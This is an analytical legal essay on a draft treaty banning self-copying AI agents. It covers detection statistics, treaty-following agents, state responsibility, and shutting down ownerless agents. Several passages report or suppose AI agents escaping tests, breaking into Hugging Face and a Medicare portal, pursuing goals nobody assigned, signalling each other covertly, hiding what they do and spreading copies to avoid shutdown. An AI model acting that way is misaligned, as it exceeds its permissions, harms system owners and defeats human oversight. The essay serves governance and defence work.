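A government that retaliated after every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only five of the 765 periods without one contain a violation, or about one in 150.

These figures are invented, but they make it possible to see what would help. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Chance that an alarm means a state violation |
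|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Investigators detect every violation | 21% |
| Investigators detect only half of violations | 12% |
| Ownerless agents cause signs in 5% of other periods instead of 20% | 49% |
| A second clue appears, which accompanies 60% of detected violations and 5% of false alarms | 74% |
| Three alarms occur in a row, and any violation lasts for all three periods | 83% |
| States violate the ban in 1% of periods instead of 5% | 4% |

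Better detection hardly helps, because most alarms come from agents that no state sent. Reducing the number of ownerless agents helps much more. The one-hour limit in paragraph (b) of the draft clause should reduce their number somewhat, since fewer agents would keep running after their operators lost control of them. But if the treaty also deterred states from cheating, each remaining alarm would be less likely to mean a violation.

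A duty to report incidents could provide a second clue. Baker and colleagues reason that a host government or a cloud company can usually detect a violation on its own territory or computers before an international inspector does. If it fails to report one, it may be complicit. A cheating state could try to get around this by waiting until its agent had stolen what the state wanted, then reporting that the agent had escaped. The treaty should also require the host state to hand over the relevant logs and help remove the copies. Whether a failure to report makes that state legally responsible is a separate question.

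In the earlier example, states had six periods to notice cheating, and waiting for three alarms would use up half of them. The 83 per cent is also optimistic because it depends on false alarms occurring independently, whereas an escaped agent might keep spreading for months and cause one alarm after another.

Baker and colleagues suggest responses short of abandoning the treaty. The parties could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation or demand more intrusive checks at a particular site. If doubts remain, they could demand a temporary shutdown of some computers or impose partial penalties.

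### Agents built to obey the treaty

Developers could also build the ban into the agents themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their principals' instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. The treaty would bind states as usual, and developers would also design the agents to apply its text. Such an agent would refuse an officer's order to spread through a foreign ministry's network. Other governments would then have less need to see the officer's orders, which could ease the conflict between transparency and security.

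AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI says it trained its military model, Defense Llama, on material that includes the laws of war. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research could probably make current AI systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult for more capable systems. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a goal that their developers had not assigned, so a developer's intentions do not reliably predict what an agent will do.

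Under paragraph (a) of the draft clause, an agent would also have to determine whether a server's owner had agreed to host a copy, and the agent's operator could lie about this or forge a contract. The one-hour limit is easier to build in because the agent only has to check whether a new key has arrived.

Treaty-following agents would replace only part of the inspection system. Other states would still need to confirm that a government was running the agents they had examined and that nobody had altered them since. Confirming this would probably require devices on or near the chips, which have the security problems already described. Those states would also need some assurance that the government was not secretly running other agents.

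The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy. Parties could require their companies to build the same refusals into private agents. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for AI systems that do engineering work: developers could train them to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But this would work only for agents whose developers and operators complied. A developer in a state outside the treaty would have no duty to include the refusals. A criminal could download a published model and retrain it to remove them, as could an intelligence service that wanted to break the ban and deny doing so.

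## Deciding which state answers for an agent that no state sent

Investigators may find a prohibited agent on a bank's server and never learn who sent it. The bank's government still has to decide whether it can hold another state responsible. The treaty does not bind companies or hobbyists directly. International law does not normally treat what private people do as an act of their state, and the exceptions are too narrow to cover most AI agents.

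### When an act counts as the state's own

Lawyers start from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects. Its articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat most of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. To decide whether an act is attributable, a lawyer would ask four questions in order:

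1. Did a state organ do it? Article 4 covers ministries, armed forces, courts and officials of every rank. An intelligence officer who launches an AI agent on duty acts for the state.
2. Did someone do it while exercising public authority? Article 5 covers people and companies whom the law empowers to do part of a government's work, such as a firm that runs a prison.
3. Did the state instruct, direct or control whoever did it? If so, Article 8 makes the act the state's own, even if a private person carried it out.
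4. Did the state adopt the act afterwards? Article 11 applies if a government acknowledges the act and accepts it as its own.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), applies the same articles to cyber operations.

Most disputes are about Article 8. Kubo Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. If he is right, a state that ordered an attack is responsible for it even if it had no control over the attackers afterwards, as is likely with AI agents. Control is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the United States had armed, trained and paid the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat their abuses as American acts because the evidence did not show that Washington had effective control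 of the operations. A government that subsidises an AI company has much less control than the United States had over the contras.

More rarely, a state becomes responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own, which requires more than expressing approval. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

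The four questions leave no state responsible for an ordinary commercial agent. Its developer is neither a state organ nor a company with public powers. Article 8 normally doesn't apply, because no official told anyone to do what the agent did. A state could become responsible by adopting the agent's conduct as its own, but few governments would want to claim an accident as their policy. Just Security's conclusion that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state" is too broad, because a state can be responsible for an agent that its army runs.

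Under the White House memorandum of August 2026, officials must approve each private hacking operation in writing. An agent that a government contractor used in one would therefore probably fall under Article 8, which covers people acting on a state's instructions, and perhaps under Article 5, which covers people exercising public authority. The difference would matter if the agent exceeded its instructions and entered a foreign ministry's network. Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs, and for people exercising public authority, even when they exceed their powers. But Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that Article 7 does not extend to people who only act on a state's instructions, so the ministry's lawyers would prefer to rely on Article 5.

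### Whether software can be an organ of the state

The commission wrote its articles about human conduct. Lawyers disagree over the legal consequences when a state's own AI agent does something that no official chose.

Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution needs some human conduct that contributed to the breach. Such conduct is usually easy to find. If an air defence system fires by itself and its operator has only seconds to react, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system, which is attributable to the state. Boutin finds attribution harder for a future system that evolves beyond human control, because its link to any person might be too weak. She suggests that such a system could itself count as an agent of the state under Article 8, but she dislikes the idea because it would encourage people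 to treat machines as legal persons.

Gaeta replies that the commission deliberately left causation out of attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the rules, thought that the law assigns a person's act to a state because the person was performing a state function, whether or not they physically caused the result. On this view, an AI agent is a tool, and if a soldier deploys one, the state answers for whatever it does. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent for treating the decision to deploy a nearly autonomous system as enough for attribution, but not the decision to deploy a fully autonomous one.

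Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that the commander's decision already makes the state responsible, but she worries that this is unfair to the commander. If a weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in the conditions it was tested for, the state would still be responsible only if the commander were found to have broken the laws of war. She therefore proposes, for future law, reading Article 4 as covering "organs or agents", with software among the agents. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) objects that nobody has found a legal basis for such a reading in articles written for humans.

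For agents that a state deploys, Gaeta's view seems the most persuasive, because otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by giving its software more freedom. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, reaches much the same result through foreseeability. His example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems but which spread well beyond them. He argues that a state that releases such malware should answer for its spread because the risk was foreseeable. The two arguments are compatible, because breaching a particular obligation can depend on whether the harm was foreseeable even if attribution does not.

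None of this helps with an agent that no state deployed. Software is not an organ of the United States just because an American company wrote it. Gaeta describes an earlier proposal to treat some autonomous agents as state agents and identify them by mandatory signatures in their code. The signature would be a digital letter of marque, and a state that wanted to deny responsibility for an operation would leave it out.

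### Due diligence since the Corfu Channel case

If an act cannot be attributed to any state, the injured state can still argue that another state failed in its own duty to prevent it. In the leading case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the ICJ still held Albania responsible, because Albania had watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minelaying, and it had not warned the ships. The general rule is that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

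The most useful part of the judgment for someone drafting a ban on AI agents is about evidence. The court said a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew what happened there. But a victim state cannot investigate freely on foreign soil, so it may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, even though Britain said it was collecting evidence.

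The same problem arises online. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a hypothetical case from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, attacks on private firms come from a country that refuses to cooperate with the victims' government. The victims' government breaks into that country's networks and discovers that the country's soldiers took part in some of the attacks. It can now accuse the country of carrying out those attacks through its own state organs, as well as of lacking due diligence, meaning that it failed to take reasonable steps to stop attacks from its territory. But the victims' government has to justify its own break-in as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal response to another state's breach of international law. It could not do so if it were wrong about both the soldiers and the lack of due diligence.

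Due diligence requires knowledge, which is harder to infer for an AI agent than for a minefield, because a host state that can watch a narrow channel still cannot see what every rented server is doing. Many lawyers would also hold a state responsible for what it should have known. It is unclear how much monitoring this would require, and a strict standard would have governments inspecting everyone's internet traffic.

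Verfassungsblog notes that the standard for meeting this duty also varies with the activity, the state of scientific knowledge and what the country is able to do. A government may argue that it did its best, or that nobody could have predicted what an opaque system would do. It would at least have to show that it had some regulation in place, which a country with no rules on AI agents could not do.

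Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding law in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts wrote that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard the duty as law. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed doubts, and the United States, where many leading developers are based, does not appear to have accepted it. The related rule against cross-border environmental harm is better established, but as Verfassungsblog points out, it mostly concerns physical damage. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI could have settled part of the question, but it exempts national security and defence.

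Even where the duty applies, the developer's state, the operator's state and the host state could each plausibly argue that another was better placed to prevent the harm.

### Treaties that decide in advance who answers

Three existing regimes avoid some of this argument by giving a particular state a duty before anything goes wrong.

When states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and the United States wanted to let companies in. Under the compromise, Article VI, companies may operate in space, but their state is responsible for what they do there and must authorise and continually supervise them, so an injured state does not have to answer the four questions about attribution. A 1972 convention also requires the state that launched an object to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault.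 After its satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

Under Article VIII of the same treaty, the state that registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it even after it stops working and is abandoned, however long it drifts. A similar rule for AI agents would keep a state responsible for a company's agents after the company went bankrupt. Pacholska observes that international law has no general regime of state responsibility for objects, so space law is one of the few models to copy.

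However, rocket launches are rare and hard to hide, and in 1967 governments carried out nearly all of them. No government could license every shop's customer-service agent, but it might manage to license organisations that test or run agents that can copy themselves, if the definition were narrow enough.

Shipping law uses registration to decide which state answers for a ship. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each ship should fly the flag of one state. That state keeps a register, exercises effective control over its ships and holds an inquiry after a serious accident. But in 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a flag state is not liable for illegal fishing by its vessels if it took all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent it.

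Shipowners can also register in a state with lenient rules. The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define it, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage. A lenient registry of AI agents might attract owners in the same way, and moving an agent to it could take an afternoon.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 takes a third approach. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology through a private network. The resolution requires every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, to outlaw the private development, possession and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to secure related materials and to control exports. A state breaches the resolution if it fails to adopt and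 enforce "appropriate effective" laws, but a crime on its territory is not in itself a breach. The wording gives governments a lot of discretion, and many have left gaps in their laws.

Applied to AI agents, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Rule | Developer's state | Operator's state | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence today | Reasonable steps against harm it could foresee | The same | Reasonable steps once it knows, or perhaps should know, about the agent |
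| Outer Space Treaty | Authorise and supervise tests, and answer for agents that escape | Authorise and supervise use, and answer for what the agent does | Little, unless the treaty also copies the 1972 rule that a launch from a state's territory makes it liable |
| Flag state | Almost nothing, since a shipbuilder's state has few duties once the ship has sailed | Register the agent, keep effective control and investigate accidents | Check the registration, as a port does, and report problems to the state of registration |
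| Resolution 1540 | Outlaw private work on banned agents, and make developers secure their models and test sites | Outlaw banned agents and prosecute people who run them | Outlaw hosting them, and make hosting companies check their customers |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

No official ordered or adopted the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, so it was not the act of any state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, so the United States is the state of the developer, the operator and the victim. Little international law applies to the intrusion unless it also harmed people or computers abroad.

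That leaves American law, which is unsettled. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing, but an AI agent is not an employee. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. A civil claim looks more promising. Some lawyers want a company to pay whenever its agent escapes and causes damage, while others want it to pay only if the company was negligent. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not take legal action at that time. Calo said OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but the next company could not, because the risk is now obvious.

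The UN scientific panel's brief of September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives two explanations of the incident, which point to different legal rules. The immediate explanation is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. According to Common Dreams, the brief lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response. A fault-based rule such as due diligence suits such failures, because a regulator could have required the missing precautions and a court could check whether the regulator had done so.

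The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more worried by its other explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can plan around them. If they don't, an agent could escape even though its developer and their government took every reasonable precaution. A fault-based rule would then leave the victim with nothing. Boutin, writing about military AI, raises strict liability as a possible response to unpredictable systems. Strict liability requires payment for harm without proof of fault, but she notes that states would have to agree on new rules to create it.

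Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel, by emphasizing misalignment, presents a corporate failure as a technical mystery and neglects established rules on corporate liability. They have a point about the missing precautions, and a company should not escape blame by describing its agent as uncontrollable. But misalignment excuses a company only under a rule based on fault. Under strict liability, the company would be liable for harm its agent caused even if it was not at fault, so a less predictable agent would be more expensive to test.

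A class ban would have changed the position under international law even with an American victim. The United States would have owed its treaty duties to every other party, so any of them could have complained of a breach. Under a rule like Article VI, the United States would have been responsible for the test itself. A flag-state rule would have required it to hold an inquiry. Under a rule like Resolution 1540, its compliance would have depended on whether American law required developers to secure their test sites.

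But the draft clause on self-copying agents might not have applied. Paragraph (a) covers the intrusion only if the agents started copies of themselves, or programs that continued their task, on Hugging Face's computers. Stealing data through a remote connection would not be enough.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case involved two countries, because the developer was American and the files belonged to an Australian public service.

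Australia would still struggle to attribute the act to the United States. Australia's national position, collected by CCDCOE, is that a cyber activity is attributable to a state if, for example, it is carried out by a state organ, someone exercising governmental authority, or a private group under the state's direction or control. OpenAI fits none of these descriptions, unless it was acting for the US government at the time.

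A complaint about due diligence would depend on what the US government knew in June. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for each other across separate tests since May, but OpenAI's researchers described this publicly only in August. Even if the company had noticed at once, its knowledge would not automatically be the government's. A similar incident in October would be harder to excuse, because by then members of Congress had demanded action and the UN panel had published its brief.

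Australia would also need to identify an obligation that the act breached. Governments disagree about whether international law prohibits reading files on another state's computers without damaging anything. Spies do it constantly, and states are reluctant to outlaw their own espionage. The intrusion might not have breached international law even if an American intelligence officer had carried it out.

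Australian domestic law is another option, but the main offence for accessing restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If the agent found its own way in, there may be no such person. A civil claim or a privacy investigation looks more practical, though any penalty might be hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets in Australia.

The treaty models give clearer answers, but those answers depend on who was running the agent. If OpenAI was running it, the United States would answer under a rule like Article VI as both the developer's and the operator's state. If a customer was running it, the customer's state would have the main duty, and that state could be Australia. Under a flag-state rule, Australia could ask the state of registration to investigate. Under a rule like Resolution 1540, Australia would have grounds for complaint only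 if another government had failed to pass or enforce the necessary laws. The state hosting the agent would be useful mostly as a source of logs.

The draft clause does not cover this case if the agent only read files and did not copy itself. Making someone answer for such incidents would require either a wider ban or a separate duty to supervise agents that can break into other people's systems.

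### Which duty fits which agent

No one of these rules suits all four kinds of agent without a state principal.

If an agent escapes from a developer's test, the developer's state should answer for it without proof of fault, as under the Outer Space Treaty. Only that state could have inspected the test site beforehand. It can also recover the cost from the developer or make the developer buy insurance.

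If an operator abandons an agent or loses control of it, the operator's state should be responsible for it. This requires a register of agents, like those for ships, and a rule that the state remains responsible after the operator goes bankrupt, as states do for satellites that no longer work. The developer's state should not be responsible for years of use by strangers, just as a shipbuilder's state is not responsible for how a captain navigates.

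Strict responsibility would be harsh on a state when a hobbyist launches an agent to act on the agent's own behalf. No government can supervise everyone with a laptop, and a state that faced unlimited claims over its hobbyists' agents would probably not sign. Duties like those in Resolution 1540 would fit better. Each state would have to make such launches a crime and enforce the law. The host state would also have to make hosting companies identify their customers, and respond when it learns of the agent. Victims might still go without compensation unless the treaty set up a fund.

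A state that uses an agent and denies it is already responsible under the ordinary rules of attribution, but the victim lacks proof. A rule like Article VI would make some denials less useful. For example, a government that claimed its agent had escaped from a domestic company's test would be responsible for the escape. It could still avoid responsibility by blaming foreign criminals, so the host state would need to hand over its records. If a state refused to release relevant records, the Corfu Channel judgment suggests that a tribunal could draw inferences from other evidence, but the inferences would have to be very strong.

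A draft article that puts these duties together might read:

> (1) Each party shall authorise and supervise every organisation in its jurisdiction that tests or operates an AI agent able to start copies of itself. If such an agent breaks the ban, the party is responsible as if it had broken the ban itself, even if the organisation has lost control of the agent or no longer exists. The developer's state is responsible until the developer hands the agent to an operator, and the operator's state is responsible after that. (2) Each party shall make it a crime for any person in its jurisdiction to launch a prohibited agent, and shall require hosting companies to identify their customers. (3) A party that knows, or has received credible notice, that a prohibited agent is running on its territory shall warn the states at risk, preserve the relevant records, share them with those states and take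 all feasible steps to stop the agent.

Paragraph 3 avoids most of the argument over what a government knew by relying on notice from another state. Britain had to persuade a court that Albania must have seen the minelayers, but a government that had received the address of a server could not claim ignorance. The words "all feasible steps" allow for countries with little technical capacity, but they also give an unwilling government an excuse for not acting.

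Paragraph 1 leaves a gap for published models. A developer might release a model for anyone to download, and a criminal might turn it into an agent two years later. Under the draft, the developer's state would not answer for the agent, because the developer built only the model. Making that state responsible would close the gap, but it would nearly amount to a ban on publishing capable models, which many governments and companies would oppose.

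The most serious objection is political, because Paragraph 1 puts most of the burden on the states with the leading AI companies, which the ban needs most. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by accepting Article VI when they were almost the only countries launching anything. Each also gained a claim against the other for any damage. American and Chinese negotiators might see a similar advantage, but their countries would be accepting responsibility for private companies whose agents already escape, whereas private spaceflight in 1967 was mostly an idea.

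## Stopping agents that nobody runs

Most treaties rely on threats, such as sanctions for states that break the rules and prison for people who do. These threats work only before an ownerless agent starts running. The risk of prison might stop a hobbyist from launching one, but jailing him afterwards doesn't switch it off. Retaliating against the host state punishes a government that may not know the agent is there. An agent that plans ahead might respond to the threat of shutdown by hiding more copies of itself. A ban therefore also has to settle who may stop the agent, who must help, and how quickly.

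### Pirates and ships without a nationality

The law of the sea has long dealt with ships that no government answers for. On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state may act against it, but the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea makes exceptions. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy or has no nationality. Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. The United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* adds that all states must cooperate against piracy "to the fullest possible extent".

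The rules give states less power over a ship that merely lacks a nationality. Article 110 allows a warship to board it but does not specify what the boarding state may do next. The United States prosecutes drug smugglers it finds on such ships, while some other governments think a state needs a further connection to the ship before it can try the crew.

These powers work at sea because boarding a ship there doesn't intrude on anyone's territory. A ship is also in one place at a time, and a court can try the people aboard. If a warship boards an innocent ship, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss, which gives navies a reason to check first.

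An AI agent does not fit the definition of piracy well. Article 101 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers acts "for private ends by the crew or the passengers of a private ship". An ownerless agent has no crew, and it is hard to say whose private ends it serves. The acts must also take place on the high seas or somewhere else outside every state's jurisdiction. Drafters could not simply declare rogue agents to be pirates, because even widening the definition to cover more violence at sea would require amending the convention, as the Institut de Droit International (2023), a body of international lawyers, observed.

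Location is the bigger problem, because a server is always under some state's jurisdiction. Even a data centre on a ship has a flag state, and one in orbit has a state of registration. A navy chasing a suspect must stop when the suspect enters another country's territorial waters, and an agent can cross a border in seconds by copying itself to a server abroad. When Somali pirates used their own coastal waters as a refuge, the UN Security Council authorised foreign navies to pursue them there from 2008, but only with the consent of Somalia's government. The same approach to AI agents would need either the host state's consent each time or a treaty in which that state had already agreed to act.

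The right to board is still a useful model. A treaty could let any party that reasonably suspects an agent of being ownerless ask the host state to check it, and make that party pay if the suspicion was unfounded.

### How police take down criminal networks

Police already stop software that spreads across borders. Their usual target is a botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls without the owners' knowledge. Two recent operations involved networks that needed little or no human attention, which makes them the closest precedents for stopping an agent that nobody runs.

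Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, spread by attaching itself to ordinary program files, so it kept growing without any effort from its operator. The infected computers passed instructions to each other, so police had no central server to seize. According to *Peer Pressure* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike's account of its own operation, each computer kept a list of others, checked every 40 minutes that they were online, and accepted any machine that replied correctly. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike used this weakness to replace the real entries on these lists with its own computers, which cut more than 15,000 machines off from the operator.

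The operation also needed governments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how American authorities seized internet domains linked to Sality and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, had been helping since 2017 and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. The malware remains on the infected machines until their owners remove it.

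CrowdStrike points out that Sality's operator could not fix the weakness, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. An AI agent that writes code might fix a similar flaw within hours of noticing the attack.

The second network, made up of computers infected with a worm called PlugX, probably had nobody running it. Its operators had stopped using the internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions, and in 2023 researchers at the French company Sekoia took the address over for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 active each day. The researchers warned that someone else could take over a "dead" botnet in the same way.

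Sekoia could now send a command that made the worm delete itself, but doing so would alter strangers' computers in foreign countries. It left the decision to each government, which Security Affairs calls "sovereign disinfection". Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infections and 22 showed interest in removing them. Only ten set up a legal framework for removal, according to The Hacker News (2024), and the campaign sent commands to 5,539 addresses. The FBI first tested the command to check that it did no other damage. It then obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed the worm from about 4,258 U.S. computers, the U.S. Department of Justice said.

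The PlugX worm was about as easy a case as governments are likely to get. A way to remove it was ready, and no government had an obvious reason to protect it. Most countries still did nothing, probably because they had no procedure for approving the removal and no duty to create one.

Hosting companies can speed up a shutdown when they cooperate. In the Netherlands, police seized some of the 200 servers behind a botnet of at least 17 million devices, and the hosting company then shut down the others, according to the blog post *Dutch Police and NCSC Operation Shuts Down A Botnet With 17M Devices* (2026).

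Many networks come back, however:

- *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research by Edwards and colleagues on companies that hosted spam, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks.
- *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined two rounds of seizures of websites that sell attacks on other sites. Many returned quickly, some within hours.
- In May 2025 Microsoft and police forces took down or blocked 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Trend Micro saw its activity return to usual levels over June and July.
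- Police acted against StealC, another password thief, in June 2026 and had to do so again in November, when they took down 102 of its servers, Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports. In between, its operators had moved partly to a "bulletproof" host, a company that ignores complaints, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*.

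These networks recovered because people rebuilt them. An ownerless agent has nobody to rebuild it, so a takedown of a simple one might last. But an agent that can rent servers and change its own code could rebuild itself, and police would have no suspect to arrest.

### What a ban could require of host states

Each duty that would help stop an agent also costs something and gives someone an opportunity for abuse.

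| Duty | Cost | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies check who their customers are | Slower sign-ups and more staff, which is hardest on small firms | A government could use the records to find anonymous journalists |
| The state runs a contact point at all hours | Little for a rich state, but a poor one may have few specialists | An impostor could send requests in another state's name |
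| The state has an agent suspended within a set time | Mistakes interrupt hospitals and businesses | A government could call a critic's website a prohibited agent |
| Hosting companies preserve the agent and its records | Storage and legal work | Police could search customers' data for unrelated purposes |
| Companies and states report incidents | Firms risk lawsuits and bad publicity | An intelligence service could learn about weaknesses before anyone repairs them |

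Customer checks would make it harder for an agent to rent a server for itself, although it might use a stolen identity or pay a person to sign up. Without such checks, an official order can also affect more people than it targets. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

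Most of the other duties have precedents. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to keep a contact point available at all hours. It also lets one party ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request. The nearest model for shutdown within a set time is an EU regulation that gives online platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. If the order comes from another member state, the authorities where the platform is based have 72 hours to check it for serious errors.

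Politically motivated requests are a realistic danger. Governments have used Interpol's wanted notices to pursue dissidents abroad, although Interpol's constitution forbids political cases. Suspending an agent rather than deleting it helps, because a cloud company can usually pause a rented machine and save its memory and disk. This preserves the evidence and lets the customer resume if the request was wrong. Pausing an infected hospital computer might endanger patients, so the state might have to disconnect it from the internet or remove only the agent.

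A draft article might read:

> (1) A party with evidence that a prohibited agent is running on another party's territory may ask that party to suspend it. The request shall identify the computer and include the evidence. (2) The host state shall check the request and have the agent suspended within 24 hours, and shall preserve the agent and its records for at least 60 days. If it refuses, it shall give its reasons to all parties. (3) A host state that cannot act in time shall accept help from another party of its choice. (4) A party that makes an unfounded request shall compensate anyone harmed by the suspension.

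Whether 24 hours is fast enough depends on how quickly the agent spreads. Suppose each copy starts b new copies a day on average. A share s of the copies run in states that remove them after t days, and the rest run in states that take u days. The agent dies out if each copy starts fewer than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it:

> b[st + (1 − s)u] < 1

Suppose each copy starts a new one every four days, so b is 0.25. Cooperating states take one day to remove a copy, and other states take 30. The agent then dies out only if about 90 per cent of copies run in cooperating states. If cooperating states cut their response to one hour, the necessary share falls only to 87 per cent. If the other states instead cut theirs to 15 days, it falls to 79 per cent.

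These numbers are invented, but they suggest that once most states respond within a day, getting the slowest to respond matters more than making the fast ones faster. The model also assumes the agent doesn't choose where its copies go. If the agent learned which hosts were slow to react and copied itself there, s would fall.

No legal procedure would be quick enough to stop an agent that spreads very fast. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. An agent that had to carry a large model with it would spread much more slowly. If an agent's copies called a remote model instead, the company supplying that model could cut them off faster than any government could.

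### When the host state does not act

If a host state ignores a request to stop an agent, the victim state may want to break into the server and stop the agent itself. It might justify this as a countermeasure, but the International Law Commission's articles allow countermeasures only to make the host state comply with its obligations. The victim must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible.

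Countermeasures suit an unwilling host state better than an unable one. A party that ignored a valid request would have broken the treaty, but a poor country that had taken every step it could would not have, so the victim would have no breach to respond to. The same is true of a state outside the treaty, unless it had failed in due diligence. Lawyers could also object that a countermeasure is supposed to press the host state to do its job, whereas deleting the agent does that job for it.

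The plea of necessity doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, so it fits ownerless agents better. It allows a state to break an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and a state that contributed to the danger cannot invoke it. If an agent had escaped from a badly supervised American company, the United States might be unable to invoke necessity to break into a server in Brazil.

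The commission's example of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested. Two years later, governments agreed on a convention that allows coastal states to intervene in such accidents on the high seas. They must normally consult the flag state first and must pay for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. A treaty on agents could copy this sequence of consultation, limited intervention and compensation, though states will be more reluctant to allow intervention on their own territory.

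Some governments also claim a right of self-defence against armed groups in a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many others reject the claim, and few agents would cause damage comparable to an armed attack.

The victim also has to be right about what it is attacking. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack, and proper attribution emerged as a key need. The participants learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. A government that had taken countermeasures in the first round could have hit a state that was also a victim. Leaving the decision to software would add to this risk. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* warns that systems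 that automatically hack back across borders would have to make complex legal and factual judgments, and that mistakes could escalate a conflict.

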